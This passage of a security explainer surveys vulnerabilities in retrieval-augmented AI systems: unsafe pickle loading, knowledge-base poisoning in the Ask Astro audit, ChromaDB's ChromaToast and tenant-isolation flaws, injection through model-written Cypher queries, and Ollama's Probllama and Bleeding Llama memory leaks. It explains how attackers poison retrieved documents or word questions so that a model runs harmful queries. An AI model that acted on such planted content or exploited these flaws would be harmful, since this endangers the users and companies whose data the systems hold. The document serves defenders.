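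The first notice, CVE-2025-54988, named Tika's PDF module as the affected package because the hostile file enters there. The second notice, *CVE-2025-66516* (Allison, 2025), explained that the faulty code was in tika-core, so a team that had upgraded only the PDF module was still vulnerable and needed tika-core 3.2.2 or later. The first notice also didn't mention that the PDF parser was in a different package in the 1.x releases. Scanners that compare installed packages with published CVEs would presumably have missed both kinds of installation until the second notice.

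### Saved files that run code

Building an index takes time, so frameworks save it to disk and reload it at the next start. It is unsafe to assume that this file is the program's own data, as developers naturally do, when a team downloads a ready-made index or keeps its indexes in a shared folder that others can change.

Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, is one of the formats that can run an attacker's code when loaded. Wang and colleagues found that this kind of unsafe deserialisation is the most common flaw in how programs load model files and similar resources. According to OSV's *CVE-2024-14021* (2026), LlamaIndex up to version 0.11.6 opened a pickle file without any check when loading one type of saved index (BGEM3Index). This is harder to exploit than an upload flaw because the attacker has to supply the index folder and someone has to load it.

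LangChain had a similar flaw in its code for FAISS, a library for searching embeddings. NVD's *CVE-2024-5998 Detail* records that the flaw allowed arbitrary commands to be run. According to Miggo's *CVE-2024-5998* (2024), the repair added a parameter that developers must set before the function will load such data. This alerts developers to the risk, but those who set the parameter just to get the program running are as exposed as before. A more thorough repair is to save the embeddings and text in formats that can hold only data, such as JSON or plain arrays of numbers.

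A PDF can also lead a parser to a pickle file. The library pdfminer.six keeps character-mapping tables as pickle files in its own folder, and each PDF names the table it needs. GitLab's *CVE-2025-64512* (2025) explains that a PDF could name a file in another folder, which the library would then load and run. This combines path traversal with unsafe deserialisation. The attacker must first get a second file with the right filename ending onto the server, which an upload feature may allow. According to Debian's *CVE-2025-64512*, version 20251107 fixes the flaw.

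### Who may add or replace a document

A harmless, well-formed file can still come from someone with no right to add it. Ammann and colleagues recommend access limits to protect a knowledge base from corruption, but they describe them mainly as limits on who may read it. Write permission needs a separate check that covers every route by which a document can enter.

Open WebUI, which lets teams share knowledge bases, had three flaws of this kind. One involved a function for processing batches of files. The code for managing knowledge bases checked the user's permissions before calling this function, but anyone with an account could also call it directly over the network. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2742* (2026), a user with permission only to read a shared knowledge base could therefore replace its files. The assistant would then use the replacements to answer everyone's questions, and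 the system kept no record of the unauthorised change.

Version 0.8.6 fixed that flaw. Rapid7 reports that before version 0.9.5, a user who knew the identifier of another person's private file could attach the file to their own folder or knowledge base and read it. Before version 0.10.0, the ordinary upload route accepted a knowledge base's identifier without checking that the user could write to that knowledge base, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-59217* (2026).

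In the first and third cases, the developers had written the right check, but on a different route. Putting the check inside the function that writes to the database prevents new routes from bypassing it by accident.

### The Ask Astro audit

Most advisories cover one flaw in one package, but in 2024 the security company Trail of Bits examined a whole RAG application in *Auditing the Ask Astro LLM Q&A app*. Ask Astro is an open-source chatbot that answers technical questions about the products of Astronomer, a data workflow software company. It uses Weaviate as its vector store, LangChain to connect the parts, and Apache Airflow to schedule ingestion. Trail of Bits chose it because it was well built and served as a reference design, so other developers were likely to copy it.

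Ask Astro ingests official documentation and blog posts, but also GitHub issues, Stack Overflow threads and code that users submitted to a public registry. When someone asks a question, a language model rewords it in two ways to improve the search. Weaviate finds matching documents, a reranker sorts them, and a model filters out irrelevant ones before the final answer.

| Finding | Severity | Part affected | Repair reported |
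|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted sources stay in the knowledge base | High | Ingestion | None |
| Commenters can hide or forge GitHub threads | Low | Ingestion | Fixed in Ask Astro |
| Crafted input can alter a database query | Medium | Retrieval | Fixed in Weaviate's Python client |
| A question can make the rewording step produce too much text | Low | Question handling | None, but Astronomer limits request rates in production |

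In the most severe finding, an attacker who knew the ingestion schedule could use several fake accounts to post a false discussion just before a run and delete it afterwards, with no need for malformed input. Forum moderators would find nothing to remove, but Ask Astro would keep its copy and use it in answers. The application skipped Stack Overflow answers with a score of zero or less, but otherwise treated forum posts as being as reliable as the official documentation. Trail of Bits attributed this mainly to Ask Astro being a reference design, which wouldn't normally include the moderation a company needs in production.

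The GitHub finding involved two bugs. First, Ask Astro removed boilerplate text from issues with a search pattern that matched everything from one phrase to the last occurrence of another. By repeating the closing phrase in a new comment, someone could make the software delete the discussion in between. Second, Ask Astro joined each issue and its comments into one block of text with simple headings for title, date and author. If a comment imitated those headings, the model read it as a separate issue written by whomever the attacker named. GitHub reliably records who wrote each comment, but Ask Astro converted that record into text that anyone could imitate. This defeats the common advice to trust statements from the vendor's own staff, because an attacker can forge the author's name.

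The database flaw was in version 3 of Weaviate's Python client. The client was supposed to mark quotation marks in a user's input as ordinary text, but it mishandled those that followed more than one backslash. An attacker could therefore end the quoted text early and make the database read the rest of the input as part of the query. The attacker couldn't change data this way, but could read a second collection in the same query. This matters little for Ask Astro alone, since its documents are public, but it could expose a company's internal documents if they were kept in the same Weaviate installation as those for its public chatbot.

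In the last finding, a question containing instructions could make the model write far more than two rewordings, which costs money and might use up the account's limit with the model provider. The pipeline uses the rewordings only to find documents, so an attacker couldn't plant a false answer this way.

Trail of Bits recommended removing documents from the vector store as soon as they disappear from the source. It also warned against leaving quality control to forum moderators, whose priorities may differ from the company's, and advised having people review the stored documents regularly. It added that each parsing step needs tests with simulated attacks as well as ordinary files.

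### One uploaded file, step by step

Suppose a hostile customer opens a support ticket and attaches an Outlook message containing a link and a PDF. The customer has prepared the message to try most of the attacks above.

1. The connector copies the message from the ticketing system. It should record the sender and store the message with that customer's ticket. It should have no permission to replace company policies, whatever document identifier the message supplies.
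2. The loader works out the file types. It should inspect the contents as well as the extension and accept only formats on a short list. If the "PDF" is really PostScript, this check stops it.
3. The loader saves the PDF to a temporary folder. It should generate its own file name, so that a name with steps to a parent folder has no effect.
4. The parser opens the PDF and finds an XFA form with an external entity, along with a request for a character table from another folder. It should refuse external entities and load tables only from its own folder.
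5. If the loader is set to follow links, it reads the one in the message. It should check the address against the sites it is allowed to visit, refuse internal addresses, and repeat both checks at each redirect.
6. The pipeline stores the chunks and saves the index. It should keep the sender's identity in a separate metadata field, where text in the message can't imitate it. The index should be in a data-only format, in a folder that only the ingestion process can change.
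7. A month later, support staff recognise the ticket as fraudulent and delete it. The pipeline should then delete its chunks too. If the PDF was well formed and simply stated a false refund rule, it will have passed every earlier check.

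## What goes wrong in vector stores and the code that queries them?

A vector store is normally a server that takes requests from other programs over the network. These requests create a collection (a named group of chunks, like a table in a database), add chunks to it or search it. The server has to check who sent each request and whether its contents are safe to act on. In ChromaDB's most serious known flaw, both checks failed on the same request.

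### ChromaToast

Different embedding models suit different material, such as technical manuals or text in several languages, so ChromaDB lets a client choose a model when it creates a collection. The server then downloads that model from Hugging Face and loads it. In *ChromaToast Served Pre-Auth*, Tonglet (2026), of the AI security company HiddenLayer, showed that an attacker could use this feature to run code on the server without logging in. The flaw is CVE-2026-45829, also known as ChromaToast.

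The first fault is that the server accepts any model the client names. Most models consist of numbers and a description of a standard architecture, but some need their own Python code. The Hugging Face library runs that code only if the caller sets the `trust_remote_code` flag, so that whoever loads the model can decide whether to trust its publisher. ChromaDB let the client set the flag, so an attacker could publish a model with hostile code on Hugging Face and have the server run it.

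ChromaDB checked the extra settings that came with the model's name and rejected any value that wasn't a simple type, such as text, a number, a list or a true/false value. That keeps out complex Python objects, which may be all the developers wanted. But the dangerous flag takes the value "true", which passes. The server should also have checked whether the client had permission to turn on this setting. Three of ChromaDB's built-in embedding functions passed the settings to the model loader in this way.

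The second fault is the order of two steps. In simplified form, the server did this:

```
settings = load_settings(request)    # downloads the model and runs its code
check_credentials(request)           # refuses the client, but too late
```

*CVE-2026-45829*, Lammerts's (2026) analysis for the security company Hadrian, suggests that the developers thought of the first step as lightweight parsing. That step's name in the real code suggests that it only reads a configuration from JSON, so a developer skimming the code would hardly expect it to fetch a program from the internet. The attack is also easy to miss in the logs, because the server returns an error after running the attacker's code and the entry looks like an ordinary failed request.

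Tonglet's proposed repair checks credentials first and discards the extra settings:

```
check_credentials(request)
settings = load_settings(remove_extra_settings(request))
```

Lammerts would instead remove five named settings, including `trust_remote_code`, and pass on the rest. Tonglet's version is probably safer, because a list of forbidden names won't block dangerous settings that the library adds later. Lammerts's list also includes `revision`, which a careful user needs to pin a model to a reviewed version. A company that uses two or three embedding models could have the server accept only those.

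### When the credential check comes first

HiddenLayer's *Post-Authentication RCE via update_collection* (2026) describes CVE-2026-45833, a flaw in how ChromaDB handles requests to change the embedding model of an existing collection. Here the server correctly checks the client's credentials and permission first, but it then loads the new model with the same function and dangerous flag as before. Any user with permission to update a collection can therefore run code on the server. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3814* (2026) gives the flaw a CVSS score of 9.4 and lists versions 0.4.17 to 1.5.9 as affected.

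Authenticating users doesn't make the models they name safe to load. An administrator might well let an ingestion job or a junior developer update a collection, because the permission seems minor. But if an attacker with that permission names a malicious model, its code runs with the rights of the server process and can read every collection on the server, along with any passwords and API keys stored there.

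Lammerts describes another variant, which he attributes to HiddenLayer, that targets a different client. An attacker with an account saves a hostile model setting in a shared collection. When a colleague uses that collection, ChromaDB's client library reads the setting from the server and loads the model on the colleague's machine. Moving the server's credential check doesn't prevent this, because the client library accepts whatever settings the server sends.

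### Which installations are vulnerable

ChromaToast affects ChromaDB's Python server from version 1.0.0 onwards. It doesn't affect the Rust server, which `chroma run` and the official Docker images have used since that version. According to Lammerts, the attack also requires two optional packages for loading models, though most self-hosted installations have them.

Some companies have the vulnerable package without running the vulnerable server. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-45832*, which covers a related flaw, the company's AI products include an affected version of ChromaDB but don't run its Python server by default, and one uses ChromaDB only as a library. A scanner that checks package versions would still flag these products.

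For the same reason, the published share of vulnerable servers is too high. Tonglet found that 73 percent of the ChromaDB servers visible on the internet ran version 1.0.0 or later. SecurityWeek and Orca Security, a cloud security company, report that all of these servers are vulnerable, but some run the Rust code.

ThaiCERT's *Critical ChromaDB Vulnerability Could Allow Attackers to Take Over Servers* wrongly describes installations on purely internal networks as unaffected. Outsiders can't reach these installations directly, but an attacker who has taken over an employee's laptop can.

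Red Hat's *CVE-2026-45829* gives the vulnerability a severity score of 10, the maximum, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-311* (2026) gives it 9.3. OSV uses a newer version of the scoring system and lowers the score because the known exploit code is a proof of concept.

### Is there a fix?

Sources disagree about whether version 1.5.9 fixes ChromaToast. Tonglet describes the flaw as unpatched as of 1.5.8. Orca Security advises users to upgrade to 1.5.9 but says the fix is unconfirmed, and ThaiCERT also reports no official confirmation. The dates may explain the confusion. Version 1.5.9 came out on May 5, 2026, according to pepy.tech's download statistics page, *chromadb*. Tonglet's article appeared thirteen days later, but a reader could easily take "as of 1.5.8" to mean that 1.5.9 was safe.

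On May 19, Lammerts tested a server he had set up with version 1.5.9 and authentication turned on. The server refused an ordinary request without credentials, but ran his test code when such a request specified a hostile model. The development version also still contained the faulty code.

OSV listed 1.5.9 as affected in June and gave no fixed version. OSV's *CVE-2026-45830* (2026), which covers a related flaw and was updated on October 28, still lists 1.5.9 as the last affected version. PyPI's *Chroma*, the package's download page, shows 1.5.9 as the current release, although the developers say there that they release on Mondays. The Python server appears to have no fixed release as of early December 2026.

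Upgrading therefore doesn't solve the problem. Version 1.5.9, the newest, made up 61 percent of ChromaDB downloads in the quarter that pepy.tech covers, so many users already have it and may assume they are protected.

The disclosure dates are also in dispute. According to Tonglet, HiddenLayer first reported the flaw on February 17, 2026, through the contact on ChromaDB's security page. It tried other email addresses a week later and an industry group for sharing security information on March 5. On April 16, it tried all of these channels again, along with social media. It received no reply and published on May 18, 90 days after the first report.

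Lammerts dates HiddenLayer's first report to November 28, 2025, and says Chroma acknowledged it on December 16. However, SecurityWeek attributes a November report to an independent researcher known as Azraelxuemo, who says Chroma never responded. Lammerts probably combined the two researchers' reports. Either way, the developers had at least three months to fix the flaw before it became public.

### Protecting a server without a patch

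The researchers recommend switching to the Rust server and letting only trusted machines connect. But a company that switches will probably have to add its own login, a drawback the researchers don't discuss. Chroma, the company behind ChromaDB, states in its migration log that version 1.0.0 no longer provides built-in authentication. Some of the old authentication code evidently remains in the Python server, since Lammerts used it in his test.

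A reverse proxy, a server that checks each request before passing it on, can do this. It also helps a company that has to keep the Python server, because it stops anonymous requests before they reach ChromaDB. That would block the anonymous attack described in VulnCheck's *Chroma 1.5.9 Unbounded HNSW Index Parameters Memory Exhaustion*, where a request to create a collection contains index settings so large that the server runs out of memory. A proxy that only checks logins won't stop a malicious employee from exploiting CVE-2026-45833.

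Lammerts also suggests blocking the server's connections to Hugging Face if it doesn't need them. The attacker would then have to put a hostile model on the server's own disk. That is much harder, but could still be possible if a document loader on the same machine has a path traversal flaw like the one in Unstructured.

### Text that becomes part of a query

Applications seldom search by similarity alone. They usually add a filter, such as a customer's name, and some vector stores keep their chunks in an ordinary SQL database where that filter becomes part of a query. The simplest way to write such a query is to join pieces of text:

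```
query = "SELECT text FROM chunks WHERE customer = '" + name + "'"
run(query)
```

The quotation marks show where the name starts and ends. A customer called O'Brien will cause an error, because the database reads the apostrophe as the end of the name and can't parse the rest. In an SQL injection attack, the attacker writes the rest so that it is valid SQL. For example, it could add a second condition that is true for every row, and the search would then return every customer's chunks.

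The repair is to send the name separately, as a parameter:

```
query = "SELECT text FROM chunks WHERE customer = ?"
run(query, [name])
```

The database now works out the structure of the query without using the name, so it treats whatever the name contains as a value to compare with the customer column. Marking special characters as ordinary text can also work, but it's easy to get wrong. The Weaviate client in the Ask Astro audit, for example, mishandled backslashes. Parameters can't stand for table or column names, so if users can choose one, the program should check their choice against a fixed list.

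CVE-2025-1793 covers SQL injection in several of LlamaIndex's vector-store integrations, the adapters that connect the framework to different databases. In version 0.12.21, these adapters put outside text directly into SQL, which could let an attacker read or change other users' data. Applications were exposed if they copied identifiers or filters from web requests instead of generating them all themselves. Version 0.12.28 fixed the flaw.

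MindsDB's Weaviate integration (CVE-2024-45846) ran injected text as Python code. MindsDB lets people query many kinds of systems in SQL and translates each query for the target system. When translating a search condition for Weaviate, it passed part of the text to Python's `eval` function, which executed it. A user who could run a search could therefore run programs on the MindsDB server. Using parameters in the query to Weaviate wouldn't have helped, because the code ran before Weaviate received anything. A program that only needs to read a list or a number from text can use Python's `literal_eval`, which accepts plain values like these and rejects everything else.

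### Filters as structured data

ChromaDB accepts filters as structured data, with separate fields for the operator and the value, so a stray quotation mark does no harm. But if the application copies a whole filter from a web request, the user can send a "not equal to" condition where the developer expected a plain name.

The meaning of a filter can also change between versions. According to Chroma's migration log, "not equal" used to match only records that had the field, but since version 0.5.12 it also matches records that lack it. Suppose an assistant for all staff hides personnel files with the filter "department is not HR", and someone added a salary list without a department label. Before the change, the filter would have excluded the list, but now the assistant can retrieve it for any employee.

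| Chunk's department | "Is not HR", before 0.5.12 | "Is not HR", since 0.5.12 | "Is sales", any version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Returned | Returned | Returned |
| HR | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| None recorded | Hidden | Returned | Hidden |

The upgrade would reveal the salary list to everyone, with no error message and no attacker. A permission filter should therefore specify what the user may see, so that unlabelled chunks stay hidden.

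### Queries written by the model

Sometimes the language model writes the query itself. LangChain's GraphCypherQAChain answers questions from a graph database, which stores things and the relations between them. It gives the model the user's question and a description of the database, and the model writes a query in the Cypher language. LangChain then runs the query and has the model turn the results into an answer.

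In CVE-2024-8309, a user without direct access to the database could word a question so that the model wrote a harmful query, such as one that deleted data or read another customer's records. LangChain then ran the query with the application's own database rights.

Parameters can't prevent this, because the model writes the whole query, including its structure. The developer can instruct the model to write only queries that read data, but an attacker's question can contain instructions too. It is safer to treat the query as if the user had typed it. The application should then connect with a read-only database account limited to the records this user may see. A time limit is also useful, because even a read-only query can keep the database busy for hours.

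LangChain's fix added a setting, `allow_dangerous_requests`, that developers must turn on to use the class. Like the setting LangChain added for pickle files, it doesn't protect developers who turn it on.

Running Python written by a model is riskier than running a database query it wrote, because Python can do much more. An early LangChain calculator asked the model to turn a word problem into Python and then ran the result, so a question could make it run code unrelated to arithmetic (CVE-2023-29374). LangChain later replaced Python in the calculator with a library that only evaluates mathematical expressions. This kind of restriction works well for arithmetic but is harder to apply to an assistant meant to analyse data with code.

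### Reading another tenant's data

A company may keep several customers' or departments' data on one server, treating each as a separate tenant. HiddenLayer found faults in three parts of the ChromaDB code that should keep tenants apart.

HiddenLayer's *Cross-Tenant Data Access via IDOR in Collection Lookup* (2026) concerns how the server finds a collection (CVE-2026-45830). IDOR stands for insecure direct object reference, where a program opens whatever record a user names without checking that it's theirs. When a client asks for a collection by name, ChromaDB also filters by tenant, because two tenants may use the same name. When the client gives the collection's identifier, ChromaDB skips that filter. A comment in the code explains that the identifier is already unique. That's true, but the filter would also have stopped users from opening other tenants' collections. The difference is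 one condition:

```
find collection where id = requested_id
find collection where id = requested_id and tenant = tenant_of(user)
```

The tenant in the second line has to come from the user's login. If the server took it from the request, an attacker could enter another tenant's name.

An attacker needs to know the collection's identifier, which is long and hard to guess. However, the identifier is part of the URL in requests for the collection, so it can end up in server logs, which developers rarely protect as carefully as passwords.

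The second fault is in the component that decides what each user may do. According to HiddenLayer's *RBAC Authorization Bypass* (2026), ChromaDB's only built-in component for role-based access control records which actions a user may take, but not in which tenants or collections (CVE-2026-45831). An administrator who gives someone read access to one tenant has in effect given them read access to all. The component receives the tenant and collection with each request and logs them, which makes it look as if it used them in its decision. A comment in the code mentions the limitation, but administrators are unlikely to read it.

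A company could replace this component with its own, but the replacement wouldn't work for every request. HiddenLayer's *V1 API Tenant Isolation Bypass via Null Tenant/Database Context* (2026) explains that the older version of ChromaDB's network interface leaves the tenant and database blank when it requests a decision (CVE-2026-45832), so no component can check the tenant for those requests. Administrators can't turn the older interface off.

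Fixing only one or two of these faults would still let attackers in. If the developers fixed the permission component and removed the old interface, an attacker could still send a request that named their own tenant and the identifier of someone else's collection. The permission check would pass because the attacker is allowed to use that tenant, but the lookup would ignore the tenant and return the other collection.

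Moving to the Rust server doesn't fix this flaw. HiddenLayer's advisory for CVE-2026-8828, *Cross-Tenant Data Access via IDOR in Collection Lookup* (2026), reports the same missing filter in the Rust code from version 1.0.0, including the part that Chroma's own cloud service uses. HiddenLayer bases this on the source code and doesn't report a test against the cloud service. The Rust server is still the better choice because it avoids ChromaToast, but customers who must not see each other's data should have separate servers, each with its own login. Separate servers cost more to run, but they don't depend on ChromaDB checking tenants correctly.

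HiddenLayer gives all four tenant flaws a score of 8.8 and counts no loss of availability. For the flaw in the older interface, Red Hat also counts none, while NVD rates the loss as high. NVD's rating makes sense for a RAG system, because an attacker who deletes another tenant's chunks leaves that tenant's assistant with nothing to search, even though the server keeps running.

### Milvus, Qdrant and Weaviate

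The other main open-source vector stores have had access-control and validation flaws too, though their developers have released fixes for the ones below.

Two flaws in Milvus let outsiders skip the login. In CVE-2025-64513, the component that receives requests trusted a header meant for internal use, so an outsider who added it could get full administrative access. Versions 2.4.24, 2.5.21 and 2.6.5 fixed this. In CVE-2026-26190, a network port meant for monitoring also exposed the regular data interface without authentication. Versions 2.5.27 and 2.6.10 fixed that. In both cases, the code assumed that outsiders couldn't send certain requests, but Milvus didn't block them.

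Qdrant before version 1.16.0 let a user with read-only access change where the server wrote its log, and so add text to other files on the server (CVE-2026-25628). The permission check was too weak for a request that changes the server's settings, and the code did not restrict the file path.

Weaviate had a path traversal flaw in its backup restore (CVE-2025-67818), which version 1.33.4 fixed. A user who could insert data could give an entry a name that led outside the backup folder. If an administrator then restored a backup containing that entry, Weaviate could overwrite files elsewhere on the server.

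## What goes wrong in the software that runs the model?

A model server has to obtain, store and load models as well as answer prompts, so it also accepts files, names and commands. Ollama accepts all of these on the same network port as prompts and has no built-in login.

| Input | What the server does with it | What it should check | Flaw where the check failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model name | Finds the model on disk, or contacts the registry (a server that stores models) given in the name | The name contains no steps to other folders | CVE-2024-39722 |
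| List of a model's parts | Saves each part under the identifier in the list | Each identifier has exactly the right form | CVE-2024-37032 |
| Model file | Reads the model's numbers into memory | The file holds as much data as it declares | CVE-2026-7482 |
| Chat template | Runs it to arrange a conversation into one prompt | The template can only arrange text | CVE-2024-34359 |
| Management command | Creates, copies, downloads, uploads or deletes a model | The sender has permission to manage models | Disputed, so no CVE |

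An employee who types questions into a company's assistant normally controls only part of the prompt. To use the other inputs, an attacker needs either a network connection to the model server or an administrator who will load a model the attacker has prepared.

### Names that become file paths

Ollama's best-known flaws of 2024 came from names and paths in management commands. *Ollama DNS Rebinding Attack* (Doussot, 2024) showed how to steal a file from the server's disk. Someone who creates a model in Ollama can attach an adapter, a small file that adjusts the model's behaviour. Ollama validated the contents of the main model file but not those of the adapter, so an attacker could name any file the server could read as the adapter, and Ollama would pack it into the new model. The attacker could then use the push command to upload the model to a registry of their choice, because a model's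 name can include the registry's address.

The attack worked even on an installation that accepted connections only from its own machine, if a browser on that machine opened the attacker's web page. Browsers let a page exchange data freely only with the site it came from, which they identify by name. In DNS rebinding, the attacker waits for the page to load and then points the site's name to the visitor's own machine, so the browser treats Ollama as part of the attacker's site. According to Doussot, this could take as little as three seconds, and the browser could be an automated one used for web scraping. A RAG crawler that used such a browser on the same machine as Ollama could therefore have opened the page without any employee's involvement. Ollama version 0.1.29 blocked DNS rebinding in March 2024.

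CVE-2024-37032, known as Probllama, let an attacker write files outside Ollama's models folder. When Ollama downloads a model, the registry first sends a list that identifies each of the model's parts by its digest, a string of 64 hexadecimal characters calculated from the part's contents. Ollama used the digest as a file name without checking that it had this form. An attacker could set up a registry that sent a path leading out of the models folder in place of a digest, then tell Ollama to download a model from that registry. Ollama would save the attacker's file at that path. If the server ran with administrator rights, as it commonly does in a container, the attacker could replace a system file and so run their own code.

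This is the same path traversal as in the document loaders, but a digest is less obviously a file name. It's also easier to validate than an attachment's name, which can be almost anything. A digest has one exact form, so the server can reject everything else. Version 0.1.34 added that check.

*More Models, More ProbLLMs* describes six more problems, which the security company Oligo reported to Ollama in May 2024. Two let an attacker find out which files exist on the server. In CVE-2024-39722, the attacker put a path in the name of a model to push, and Ollama's error message revealed whether the path existed. In CVE-2024-39719, the attacker gave a path to the create command, which expected a file of instructions for building a model. Ollama returned a different error depending on whether the path led to nothing, a folder, or a file without valid instructions.

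An attacker can use the server's answers to work out which software and user accounts the machine has, which helps with attacks that need an exact path. Neither flaw reveals what is in a file. The server could avoid both flaws by returning the same general error in every case and writing the details to its own log.

Oligo reports that Ollama 0.1.46 fixed CVE-2024-39722. In its summary, Oligo says that Ollama had also patched CVE-2024-39719, but in its detailed entry it says that version 0.3.14 was still vulnerable. The detailed entry is probably right, since it names a later version. The other two flaws with CVE numbers, CVE-2024-39720 and CVE-2024-39721, let an attacker stop the service.

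### The GGUF file and Bleeding Llama

Ollama and llama.cpp store models in a format called GGUF. A model's tensors, which are arrays of numbers with one or more dimensions, contain what it learned in training. A GGUF file begins with a header that gives the format's version, the number of tensors and some descriptive metadata. A list after the header gives each tensor's name, dimensions, number type and position in the file, and the tensors' numbers follow that list.

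A program that reads a GGUF file therefore learns how much data to expect before it reaches the data. It can calculate the amount from the list:

number of values = product of the dimensions

bytes to read = number of values × bytes per value

Anyone can write a GGUF file by hand and put any dimensions in it. Before reading a tensor, the program therefore has to check that the file is long enough:

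start of the data + bytes to read ≤ length of the file

Ollama before version 0.17.1 didn't make this check, as the security company Cyera found in *Bleeding Llama* (2026). The flaw, CVE-2026-7482, appears when a user asks Ollama to quantize a model, which means storing its numbers less precisely to save memory. Ollama first converts every tensor to F32, a format with 4 bytes per number, and then to the format the user wants.

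A file might declare a 10 by 100 tensor in the F16 format, which uses 2 bytes per value, but contain only 10 values.

| | Values | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Declared | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Present in the file | 10 | 20 |
| Copied from elsewhere in memory | 990 | 1,980 |

The conversion code reads the 10 real values and continues reading until it has 1,000. The other 990 are whatever the server had stored in the next part of its memory. The code can't distinguish these bytes from real values, so it converts them as numbers and saves them in the new model, even if they are part of an employee's question.

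If the tensor's data starts at byte 480 of a 500-byte file, the missing check would reject the file because 480 + 2,000 = 2,480, which is past the end. According to GCVE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), the fix makes this comparison before reading and adds a second length check just before the conversion. The second check helps because a later change to the loader could let a bad file through again.

Most of Ollama is written in Go, a language that normally stops a program when it tries to read past the end of an array. Go's `unsafe` package gives direct access to memory without that protection, and programmers use it for speed or to connect to code in other languages. Cyera found that Ollama used `unsafe` only in this conversion, so nearly all of its code was memory-safe.

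### How the memory leaves the server

To use stolen memory saved in a model file, an attacker has to get the file off the victim's disk, and the bytes have to survive the conversion. Quantization normally rounds numbers, which would garble any text among the bytes. But converting from F16 to the more precise F32 loses nothing, so an attacker who asks for F32 can recover the original bytes later.

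The attacker then uses the push command to upload the model to their own server. Ollama accepted a web address as part of the model's name, as it had when Doussot described the trick two years earlier. The attack takes three requests: upload the file, create the model and push it. In Cyera's demonstration, three people chatted with a model while the attacker uploaded a file that declared a million values. The copied memory contained users' prompts, the developers' instructions to other models, and environment variables, which are settings a program receives when it starts and which often include passwords and API keys.

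Cyera warns that an attacker can leak the server's entire memory this way. A single request copies only what lies just after the tensor's data, so an attacker would probably repeat the attack and combine the results. Declaring too many values can also make the server read memory it doesn't have, which crashes it. But NewMaxx (2026), in *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE*, notes that a successful theft causes neither a crash nor an error in the log. The best evidence is likely to be a network log entry showing an upload to an unfamiliar address.

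Sources disagree about who can send the three requests. Cyera states that Ollama listens on all network interfaces by default. GCVE and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7482* state that it accepts connections only from its own machine unless an administrator changes a setting, which many do to share one server. Ollama's container image listens on all interfaces, so Cyera may have been describing containers. The default matters less for a RAG system because the orchestration code often runs on a different machine, which requires the administrator to open the port.

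### Retrieved text in memory

A shared model server receives what its users type, and in a RAG system it also receives the chunks retrieved for each question. A ten-word question can therefore come with several pages of contracts or personnel records. *Three Ollama CVEs in One Week* (Hartmann, 2026) lists this retrieved context among the data that Bleeding Llama could expose.

A leak of the model server's memory bypasses any access control in the vector store. For example, the store may correctly let only HR staff retrieve a salary list. When one of them asks about it, the orchestration code sends the relevant chunks to the model server as readable text. The same server process may also be answering someone in sales. Anyone who can read that process's memory could read the chunks without permission to search the store. Encrypting the database on disk doesn't prevent this, because the model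 needs the decrypted text.

The server's memory holds text from recent questions, not a copy of the knowledge base, so the attacker gets whatever employees recently asked about. That may be worse than a random sample, since people tend to ask about the deals and disputes they are working on. Programs usually don't erase memory as soon as they finish with it, so the text can remain there for a while after the user gets an answer.

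The environment variables may be even more valuable. Hartmann advises companies with exposed servers to replace their keys, including credentials for the vector database. An attacker with those credentials could read the whole database if it accepted connections from outside. A model server rarely needs such a key, but it may receive one if an administrator starts every part of the assistant with the same settings. Giving each program only the keys it uses would limit the damage from any memory leak.

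### The fix and its announcement

Cyera reported the flaw on February 2, 2026, and Ollama fixed it in version 0.17.1 about three weeks later. Hartmann dates the release to February 24 and NewMaxx to February 25. In Cyera's timeline, Ollama shared a proposed fix on February 25, which would be a day after the release if Hartmann's date is right. Time zones could explain a one-day difference. Cyera's other dates may also be slightly off, since its timeline includes the nonexistent date February 29, 2026.

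The release notes didn't mention the flaw, so an administrator reading them would have had no reason to update quickly. *Update dependency ollama/ollama to v0.24.0*, from Iron Bank, the US Defense Department's collection of approved software containers, reproduces the notes. They list six changes, including support for another model family, lower memory use on Apple computers and a setting to turn off automatic update downloads.

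A vulnerability scanner wouldn't have helped either, because the flaw had no CVE number. According to Cyera, Ollama asked Cyera's researchers to obtain one. They applied on March 2 to MITRE, which runs the CVE system, and still had no result on April 26. They then applied to Echo, a company authorised to assign CVE numbers, which assigned one within two days. The CVE became public in early May, more than nine weeks after the fix. During that time, most users didn't know the flaw existed, but anyone who compared the old and new code could have found it.

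The databases also describe the vulnerability differently. GCVE gives it a severity score of 9.1, or 8.8 under the newer scoring version, and describes data theft. OSV's *GO-2026-5748* (2026) mentions only a possible crash. A team that relied on the OSV entry might reasonably put off the update for another week.

### Is CVE-2026-5757 the same flaw?

CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of vulnerabilities, published *Ollama GGUF Quantization Remote Memory Leak* (2026) on April 22, before Bleeding Llama was public. It describes CVE-2026-5757, a flaw that Jeremy Brown found with the help of AI. As in Bleeding Llama, Ollama's quantization code relies on the number of values declared in a GGUF file and copies too much memory into a new model, and the attacker gets the data out with the push command.

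CERT/CC had notified Ollama on February 9, a week after Cyera, but couldn't reach anyone there. It wrote in its notice that no patch was available, although version 0.17.1 had been out for eight weeks. CERT/CC may not have known about the fix because Ollama hadn't announced it. It recommended checking the declared size against the actual data before accessing memory, and version 0.17.1 does this.

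The two numbers therefore very probably refer to the same missing check, which two research teams found independently, but no source confirms this and some details don't match. CERT/CC says an attacker could write to memory as well as read it. CVE Program's *CVE-2026-5757* (2026) also lists a use-after-free error, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. Cyera reported neither problem. The CVE-2026-5757 record names only version 0.13.5 as affected, which may just be the version Brown tested.

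Its severity score is 7.5, compared with 9.1 for Bleeding Llama. Bleeding Llama scores higher only because it is rated as causing a serious loss of availability, presumably since the attack can crash the server, rather than none.

The duplicate has created work for people who maintain Ollama packages. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-5757* treats it as a separate flaw and recommends only restricting network access. A ticket for the Fedora operating system, *CVE-2026-5757 ollama* (Sharma, 2026), was still open in August and listed no fixed version. A scanner may therefore keep reporting an up-to-date server as vulnerable. Upgrading is still the right response, but until Ollama or CERT/CC confirms that the flaws are the same, a company can't be certain it has dealt with both.

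Ollama's GGUF code is missing another size check. Rapid7 describes CVE-2026-65315, in which the server reserves as much memory as the file's metadata specifies and can crash as a result. Checking tensor sizes doesn't fix this, because the metadata contains its own length values.

### Updates as untrusted input

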